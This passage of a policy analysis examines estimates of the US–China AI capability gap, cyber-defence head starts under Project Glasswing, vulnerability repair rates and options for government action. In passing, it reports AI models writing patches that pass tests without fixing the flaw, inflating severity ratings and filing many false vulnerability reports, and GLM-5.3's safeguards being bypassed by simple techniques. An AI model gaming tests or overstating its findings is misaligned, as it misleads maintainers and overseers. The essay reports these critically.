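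The other reason is that the two models differ much more in some subjects than in others. V4 Pro nearly kept up in mathematics but fell far behind in hacking, and a single ability score averages out that difference. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses four ability scores per model rather than one. One argument for this is that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty suits both. The separate cyber score is more useful than an overall score to an official worried about cyberattacks.

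### From points to months

To convert points into time, CAISI estimates how fast the frontier moves. It plots each model's ability against its release date and uses least squares to fit a straight line through each country's frontier models. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the gap in time. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 defines a frontier model as one with a higher ability than any earlier model from the same country. It starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning.

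A simpler way to estimate the same gap is to find the earlier US model that V4 Pro matches. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months before.

A rough calculation converts points into months. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both came out in April 2026. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the US frontier gained 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a 95% margin of 28 points either way. That is about half a month at this rate, so statistical noise in the score adds little to the uncertainty about the gap.

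The pace was uneven, however, which a straight line obscures. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999. If it was among the best US models then, the frontier gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5 and about 260 in the next two months.

"Eight months behind" means that a US model, GPT-5, reached V4 Pro's level eight months earlier. The figure would be the same if GPT-5.5 had never appeared. Because the pace of progress is uneven, it doesn't predict how long Chinese developers will need to reach GPT-5.5's level. They could take longer if the April jump depended on something they lack, or less time if they can copy the methods.

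### What the margin of error leaves out

The 28-point margin mostly reflects chance in which tasks a model solved, and it assumes that the tests, settings and formula are right. CAISI also draws a band around each trend line to show the range of plausible straight lines. The band assumes that the true trend is straight, so it can't show whether the trend has bent.

Test settings alone can move a score by more than the stated margin. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer recommends. A fall from 95% to 90% correct cuts the odds of a correct answer from 19:1 to 9:1, which is worth about 130 points on that benchmark. The other domains would dilute the effect on the total, but it could still be similar in size to the margin.

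The limit on computing power matters too. CAISI allowed about a million tokens per task on the hacking and porting benchmarks, counting some kinds of token at a discount. In a study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Giving models the same limit is fair in one sense, but it can distort the gap if one model would gain more than the other from extra tokens.

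Using one model to represent a country adds another error. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, but others had come out at almost the same time. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) used the company's own index to score Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 points, two above V4 Pro. If either was better than V4 Pro, the national gap was somewhat smaller than the gap for DeepSeek. Unreleased models could widen or narrow it.

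CAISI published error margins for the scores but none for the gap, which it gave as "about 8 months". A reasonable margin would be at least a couple of months either way, though this is a judgement because no formula combines all these errors.

### The cost comparison

A country with less capable models can still win customers by charging less, so CAISI also compared prices. To find a US model similar to V4 Pro, it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, a smaller OpenAI model that scored 749 points to V4 Pro's 800.

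CAISI then calculated the full cost of the tasks that both models solved correctly. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems.

The range is wide partly because the companies price input and output tokens differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and a 2,000-token answer would cost about 18 cents on V4 Pro and 8 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. A short question that needs 10,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer would cost about 3.7 cents on V4 Pro and 4.6 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. The models may also use different numbers of tokens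 for the same task.

CAISI's choice of reference model is open to a serious objection, because it excluded US models that cost much more per token, the ones that would have made V4 Pro look cheapest. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) instead compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, because the two performed about equally on its narrow cyber tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28.

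Both comparisons can be right. CAISI's filter finds the cheapest US alternative, which is what a company choosing a model wants to know. The British comparison is better for someone worried about attackers, because it shows how far the price of a given hacking ability has fallen since a US lab first offered it. Neither comparison supports a general claim that Chinese AI is cheaper by some fixed percentage.

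### Private tests and a national interest

Outsiders can't rerun a private benchmark, so they have to trust CAISI's account of it. DeepSeek's figures suggest why CAISI still uses such tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI found the larger gap on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including both held-out sets.

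*How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis also posted on LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and publishes its data and code. Open models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on the nine public ones. This is consistent with the idea that public scores overstate open models' capabilities, though the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

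The secrecy objection applies to a limited part of the estimate. PortBench, the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI both built and keeps private, has a tenth of the weight. The widest gap was on the hacking puzzles, a benchmark that CAISI describes as public. That result has a different weakness that deserves more attention. CAISI tested V4 Pro on a subset of the tasks and estimated its 32% score on the full set using the same statistical model that it used to estimate ability. One-fifth of the weight therefore rests partly on the statistical model's assumptions.

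CAISI is also part of a government that wants a particular answer. When it published the September 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", as NIST reported. Committing to a suite in advance protects against picking tests after the fact, but CAISI already knew from that report that DeepSeek was weakest in software and cyber tasks. A body could choose a suite that favours tests of a known weakness and still keep its commitment. One of CAISI's charts also shows only the suite's benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails, although the full results appear elsewhere on the page.

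There is little sign that the pressure changed the results. In 2025 CAISI found that a comparable US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek was usually cheaper, which did not support the secretary's message. Its cyber findings also agree with those of a foreign government. In July CAISI and UK AISI each found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, although UK AISI found a wider gap in simulated network attacks. Readers can apply different weights to the published scores, as in the calculation of the 14-point and 20-point leads above. A fuller check would need an outside group to run PortBench under supervision.

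### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of the gap for DeepSeek's V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months, depending on the tests used. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the earliest closed model at the same level on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. Its estimate is close to the one suggested by the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

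| Test of V4 Pro | Earlier US model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, according to CAISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, by UK AISI | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, by UK AISI | none: V4 Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
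| Nine benchmarks, by CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

UK AISI's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The institute used 70 of them and gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 also faced, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute's range of four to seven months comes from these two results.

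AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The narrow tasks are also limited, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level, where the newest closed models have the most room to outperform open ones. The institute made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

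Estimates from the autumn are consistent with a slower catch-up after that jump, but they can't establish it. CAISI published an assessment of a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In October the research group Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its own cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is at the upper end of UK AISI's July range, but Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tasks, so the difference between their estimates may have nothing to do with the models.

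Gaps in general ability tend to be smaller than gaps in cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. A country's models can therefore be much further behind in one skill than in another.

Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but it compares whole benchmarks, while CAISI compares individual tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the approach behind Epoch's index, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100%. This lets Epoch combine results from many sources without a record of each answer, but it has less control over test conditions because different evaluators may have used different settings.

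Epoch AI's figures also show that points on its index don't convert into months at a fixed rate. In 2026, the average lag of four months corresponded to a gap of eight points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about eight points, but they came out eight months apart.

Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fitted trends to such data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Open models doubled theirs every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would reach the closed models' present level in about 3.1 months. A briefing could present either figure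 as "the gap", although the 4.4 months describe the past and the 3.1 months are a forecast. Mozilla supports open-source software, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap.

Rankings based on user preferences can show no gap at all. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on the ranking site Arena in front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found the model well below the frontier on cyber tasks. Users can't tell from how good a web page looks whether the model that built it could break into a company network.

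The estimated gap also depends on when it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a closed model first reached the level of the best open model on another Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days. Neither model had changed, but 29 more days had passed since the release. An official who compares a gap measured on release day with one measured a month later will see a false trend.

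Raschka, like Epoch AI and UK AISI, compares open models with closed ones. This approximates a US-China comparison only while the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so China led the United States by about three months in open models. If Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed, the open-closed gap would widen even if China were catching up. Counting from the day a model's parameters are released also increases the measured lag when a company offers the model online before releasing them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

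These differences mean that the estimates should not simply be averaged. A comparison by country across several abilities is best suited to export controls, which favours CAISI's method over Raschka's. A cyber agency that wants to know when attackers will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best should use the cyber gap between open and closed models. Both purposes require a recent figure, since V4 Pro is no longer the best Chinese model.

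### How a measure wears out

A testing body that regularly publishes the gap also gives developers a reason to narrow it by raising their test scores without making their models more capable. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser and co-authors in *Issues in Science and Technology*, applies to AI an observation that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Once people know how they will be judged, they work on the measure and neglect what it stands for, as when schools teach to the test. The effect can be stronger in AI because developers may train directly on benchmark tasks, sometimes by accident. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

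Gasser and co-authors think that better benchmarks will help only temporarily. They want testing bodies to check regularly whether a measure still tracks what it should, and to have each evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone revalidates it. Their warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the ceiling and top models with nearly identical scores. Both are visible in CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, where V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored at least 96%. These benchmarks still have a fifth of the weight but barely distinguish the leading models.

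They also object to combining several measures into a single score, because a model may improve on one measure and get worse on another. CAISI's total score has this weakness, although CAISI also publishes the separate results. Officials will probably keep asking for one number, and a total published with its separate results is better than a ranking alone.

Training for a benchmark distorts a comparison between countries mainly when one country's developers do it more than the other's. If US and Chinese developers trained equally hard for the same benchmark, both scores would rise and the gap might stay about right. The gap would look smaller than it is if only the Chinese developers did so. Held-out tests reduce this risk, but developers can still practise on similar tasks once they know what kind of test to expect.

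Replacing worn-out tests makes CAISI's estimates harder to compare over time. In July 2026 CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. The gap for V4 Pro had been eight months, but some of the two-month improvement may come from the change of tests. CAISI had added ExploitBench and no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro had done worst. On PortBench, which was in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. CAISI could find out how much the change of tests matters by recalculating both gaps with only the benchmarks that the two evaluations share.

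## Finding strategic opportunities in the measurements

An official who reads that one group of models trails another by some months still has to work out what the government could do about it, and by when. The work from estimate to advice has six steps:

1. State the finding in a sentence, with its range, its date and the kind of test behind it.
2. Ask what the finding makes possible, and for how long.
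3. Add the facts that model tests don't supply, such as prices, staff numbers and the time that repairs take.
4. List the actions open to the government, including waiting.
5. Estimate what each action would cost and how much it would change.
6. Say which new evidence would change the advice.

Analysts can easily forget to ask how long an opportunity will last, and a good plan may finish too late. Estimates of AI capability go out of date quickly, so advice is more useful when it names the evidence that would change it. Officials who agree on that evidence in advance can adjust a policy without reopening the whole argument.

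### A head start for cyber defenders

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It inferred that defenders with access to the best closed systems have some time to act, such as by fixing their own software, before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

Anthropic tried to use this interval in April. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model to everyone. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the partners found more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software.

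On one measure, the head start lasted a little under five months. Project Glasswing began on 7 April. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). The difference could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

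Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so other tests of the same model are worth checking. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months. Defenders may therefore have had less time to prepare for attacks on single programs than for attacks on whole networks.

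Defenders can't use the whole interval for repairs, because several other things have to happen in it:

spare time = lag − wait for access − finding and checking − writing the fix − installing it

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the repair work in Infosecurity Magazine. In October the magazine also reported a finding by Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If installing a fix takes those 90 days and each of the other three stages takes 30 days (an invented figure), the total is 180 days. Defenders would then finish about a month early if the lag is seven months, a month late if it is five, and two months late if it is four. Immediate access would save 30 days, just enough for defenders to finish on time if the lag is five months.

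### How fast maintainers repair flaws

The best public evidence on repair times comes from the open-source part of Project Glasswing. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic reports the flaws its models find to each project's maintainers and records them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault reports that Garrity found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

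The 217 entries labeled "fixed" are about 4% of the ledger's 5,083 total, but this understates the share repaired because the label misses many repairs. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 reports the dashboard lists.

Many of the reports were also too recent for a fair count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that in early September the ledger held 2,298 flaws that were either fixed or reported and awaiting a fix. So at least 2,785 of the 5,083 flaws in those categories in November, more than half, had entered them in the previous eight weeks.

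Some of the reports don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers have to spend time rejecting false reports, even though there is nothing to repair.

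Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. But the figure of 629 still overstates how much safer users are, because a released fix protects only those who install it.

| Count | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
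| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Fix released, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |

To measure the repair rate properly, an analyst would take the genuine flaws Anthropic reported in one month and count how many had a fix after 30, 60 and 90 days. Until someone publishes such figures, the dashboard allows a rough estimate. Maintainers released 208 fixes in about eight weeks, or roughly 115 a month. At that pace they would release about 460 in four months and 800 in seven, while about 4,460 reports have no known fix. The estimate depends heavily on which count is used, since the ledger's label would give only 15 fixes for the same eight weeks.

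AI models now find possible software flaws faster than people can review them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Running the models for longer would mostly add to the number awaiting review.

Companies that control their own code have done better. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic is describing its own customers' success, but the difference is plausible because a large software company can assign engineers to handle a large number of reports, while many open-source projects depend on a few people.

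### Access, repair money and staged release

Giving defenders earlier access is the option that requires the fewest resources. The weeks-long delay in giving Claude Mythos to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in spring 2026 is a clear argument for it. IFP describes a government caught unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. If CISA waited four weeks, it lost nearly a quarter of a four-month head start.

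The government could negotiate in advance for CISA to receive a model on the same day as the testing body. This would cost little beyond secure accounts and the staff to run them, though every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. Companies could benefit from a similar arrangement. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three levels of access in October.

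Access helps an agency only if the agency has staff to use it. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people, according to *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The government then furloughed the remaining staff during a 75-day shutdown of CISA's parent department. It plans to fill more than 300 posts, which Frazier and Rozenshtein consider too few.

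Funding for maintainers would address the slowest part of the work in open-source projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer costs $200,000 a year and can deal with two reports a week. A hundred engineers could work through the 4,460 open reports in about 22 weeks, or roughly five months, for about $8.5 million. The programme would therefore have to start almost as soon as the closed model appeared. Progress would be slow at first, because new engineers need time to learn a project's code and maintainers have to trust their work.

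The engineers could save time by taking the most dangerous flaws first, but they would have to rate the danger themselves. In September, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that highly, according to Garrity. Careful checking before reporting also seems to help. Cornelißen runs an AI-assisted project that verifies every flaw and includes a reproducible demonstration in each report. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The project is tiny and the figure is Cornelißen's own, but it suggests that paying for checkers could be as useful as paying for programmers.

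AI may eventually do much of the repair work, though the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often closed some routes and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The sample was small and deliberately hard, so simpler repairs may go better.

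In a staged release, trusted defenders receive a model before the public does. Project Glasswing worked this way for a closed model, and Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to warn security teams but far too short for most repairs. The US government can't order a Chinese company to wait longer, but it could help US companies agree on shared release conditions, which competition law might otherwise discourage. Frazier and Rozenshtein point to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence in antitrust cases.

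The benefit of holding a model back depends partly on how rivals catch up. If they make progress independently, a month's delay gives trusted defenders one more month with the model before the public has it, but open models catch up on the same date as they would have without the delay. If rivals learn by training on the closed model's answers, the delay also makes them catch up later. In either case, the delay hurts customers, developers, and defenders who are not on the trusted list.

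Anthropic is responding to the same pressure by giving maintainers less time. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45, instead of 90 days for all. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. The ledger offers some support for this, with two duplicates listed in September and more than 1,650 in November, though Anthropic updates it in bulk and some of those duplicates may be older. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. For other software, a shorter deadline protects users only if maintainers can meet it, which strengthens the case for funding them.

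On this evidence, a government should immediately arrange same-day access for CISA, because it is cheap, and spend most of the money on checking and repairing widely used open-source software. Staged release is a useful addition when developers will accept it. Waiting would make sense only if the danger were much smaller than the tests suggest.

Some evidence does point that way. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. VulnCheck had also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Neither fact is very reassuring, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and attackers have less use for a flaw that somebody has already repaired.

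A good briefing would state in advance which results should change the plan. For example, if most genuine reports received a fix within 60 days, additional funding should go to helping hospitals and utilities install updates. If the lag for open models fell to two months, even well-funded repairs would often come too late, and the government should do more to limit the damage from successful attacks.

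### Cheap Chinese models in American companies

The same steps apply to a commercial finding. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 rivalled leading US models at agentic work (long tasks a model carries out by itself) and cost about half as much to run. The saving varies by task, as CAISI found when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small OpenAI model, but it is often large enough to interest a business.

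American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen found that both start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good at the work. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

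That warning implies that the opportunity won't last, because government action becomes harder with each company that builds products around Chinese models. Capability tests don't measure how fast companies are adopting the models, and three well-known examples don't establish it either. Officials would need to know how many companies use the models, for what purpose, and on whose computers. The last point matters because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not send any data to China, though the model could still contain a backdoor.

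The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical user pays $2 million a year to run a Chinese model and would pay $4 million for an American one of similar quality. A ban affecting 50 contractors and utilities would cost them $100 million a year, plus the cost of switching. Extending it to 2,000 ordinary businesses would cost another $4 billion a year. Model tests can measure the price ratio and check whether the two models are equally good. The number of companies, which matters most here, has to come from surveys or purchasing records.

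The narrow ban looks reasonable even without proof of a backdoor, since testers can't rule one out and sabotage of a power grid would do great damage. The case for a broad ban is much weaker, because sabotage of a travel website would do less damage and the ban would deny its operator the same saving.

Building American open models would take longer but would give companies a reason to switch voluntarily. Subsidized models would have to close the three-month gap that Raschka found between the best Chinese and American open models, and match the Chinese models' price. If American developers did both without help, the subsidy would be unnecessary. If testers found a working backdoor in a popular Chinese model, the ban should probably extend further.

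### What test scores cannot settle

Unlike the two previous examples, export policy requires knowing why Chinese models have reached their present level. Test scores can't show how large the gap would have been without controls on chips, so a shrinking gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models trailed by ten months before the United States tightened its controls and by eight months two years later. If the gap would otherwise have shrunk to four months, the controls account for four of the remaining eight.

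Several causes could also produce the same score. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Another possible cause is better training methods. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's announcement attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. If the announcement is right, Z.ai, a Chinese company, greatly improved its model's hacking ability without training a new base model. Chip controls could still matter, because post-training also needs chips.

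Analysts can get closer to an answer by comparing laboratories that the controls affected differently. For example, laboratories with large stocks of chips might gain 50 points a month before a new rule and 45 after it, while those without stocks go from 50 to 30. The second group would have slowed by 15 points more than the first, and the rule may account for that difference. This inference holds only if both groups would have slowed equally without the rule. The comparison would be better evidence than the national gap alone, but it would remain uncertain because China has few leading laboratories, they learn from each other's publications, and some may rent chips abroad.

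Economic value is also hard to infer from test scores. A model that correctly repairs 80% of test programs could save a company a great deal if the company's existing tests catch the bad repairs automatically, but it may save nothing if an engineer has to check every repair from scratch. The value to a country also depends on how many companies do such work and whether they reorganise their work to use the model.

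Public preferences are a different kind of unknown because testing a model can't reveal them. Testers might establish that a model would speed up medical diagnosis and also make it easier to misuse patients' records, but they can't work out how much privacy people would give up for a faster diagnosis. Surveys and public consultations can inform the decision about that trade-off, and elected politicians have to answer for it.

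A rival's intentions may be the hardest thing to establish. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why even good tests work poorly in foreign policy. Governments keep some of their preferences private, misrepresent others, and act in situations where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The paper is about AI systems that help diplomats, but an analyst who tries to infer China's plans from a Chinese model faces the same obstacles. A strong hacking score is consistent with a plan to attack, a plan to sell security services, or a general effort to make the model better at programming.

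Other data can narrow these uncertainties, and governments already have ways to collect some of it.

| Question | What model tests contribute | Data to add |
|---|---|---|
| Did chip controls cause the gap? | The size of the gap at each date | Each laboratory's chips and computing use, before and after a rule |
| What is a model worth to the economy? | Its success rate and running cost | Adoption by sector, prices paid, time saved at work |
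| Which risks will the public accept? | Which harms and benefits are possible | Surveys, consultations, votes |
| What does a rival intend? | What its available models can do | Intelligence, government purchases, past conduct |

Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a quarterly survey of US AI companies under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, covering models the companies use only internally. The answers could stay confidential. IFP wants CAISI to study how foreign countries adopt AI, working with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy. It also describes a planned centre to which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks, so that others could fix the same weakness. Those reports would help show whether the cyber tests predict real harm.

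### Safety, economic gain and international agreement

Opportunities also differ in what a country hopes to gain, and this affects which facts matter most. The head start for defenders is a safety opportunity that lasts until attackers can get a similar model. A market for American open models is an economic opportunity. It depends on prices and on how firmly customers have settled on Chinese products, so it may remain after the gap in ability has closed.

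A policy can serve one of these aims and damage the other. GLM-5.3 gives criminals a powerful tool, but it also gives companies a cheaper way to scan their own code, and Z.ai released a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside it. A US ban would deprive law-abiding defenders of that saving while criminals continued to download the model. This is another reason to restrict the model only where the risk of sabotage is high.

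Z.ai's two-week delay suggests an opportunity for international agreement. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay may also have helped Z.ai advertise the model, which it was promoting for its hacking ability. Still, Chinese hospitals and banks also need time to repair their software, so the US and Chinese governments share an interest.

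The United States and China could begin by agreeing that their laboratories will warn defenders 30 days before publishing the parameters of a model with strong hacking skills. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as strong, and shared tests would help. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.3, and on 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of the model's ability to write attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Chinese testers could run the same tasks on the same published model and compare the results. Anyone could check whether a laboratory kept to the 30 days, because the announcement and the release are both public. A limit on what laboratories may build privately would be much harder to verify.

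## Deciding who should do the strategic analysis

Turning a test result into a repair programme or an agreement with China takes both people who understand the tests and people who understand budgets, law and foreign governments. A government can bring them together by extending the testing body, setting up a separate analysis office, building a team at the centre of government (in the White House or the prime minister's office), or using outside groups, some under contract and others independent.

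The analysts need technical skill and access to intelligence reports and companies' confidential data. They have to be close enough to the decision to know what officials are considering and when they must decide. They also have to be neutral enough that people who dislike a finding will still believe it.

| Arrangement | Technical skill | Secret and company data | Closeness to decisions | Neutrality |
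|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | High on models, low on economics and diplomacy | Good while developers consent | Medium | At risk if the body defends its own advice |
| Separate analysis office | Has to hire or borrow it | Good for secrets if staff have clearance, second-hand for company data | Depends on whom it serves | Can be high |
| Centre of government | Usually thin | Best for secrets, on request for company data | Highest | Lowest |
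| Outside groups | High in a few groups | Only what companies or officials grant | Low without a contract | Varies with funding and access |

No arrangement does well on everything, partly because teams closer to decision-makers tend to be less neutral. A White House team knows which decision is due this week, but may find it hard to contradict a president who has already announced a policy. An outside group can do so, though it may learn of the decision only from press reports. Governments can also combine arrangements. In October 2026 Reuters reported that officials from the US testing body were to move to the White House, which would bring some technical skill closer to decisions.

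### The case for the testing body

Two Washington think tanks want the US body to do more than test. IFP has argued for this since 2025, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made a similar case in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. AI strategy needs current technical knowledge.
2. That knowledge is scarce in government.
3. The testers have it.
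4. So the testers should do the strategic analysis, or lead it.

Some strategic decisions need current technical knowledge much more than others. The plan for cyber defenders depends on open-weight models trailing by four to seven months, and it would change if the gap fell to two. Whether to ban Chinese models in ordinary businesses depends more on how many companies use them, which a survey can establish without any model testing.

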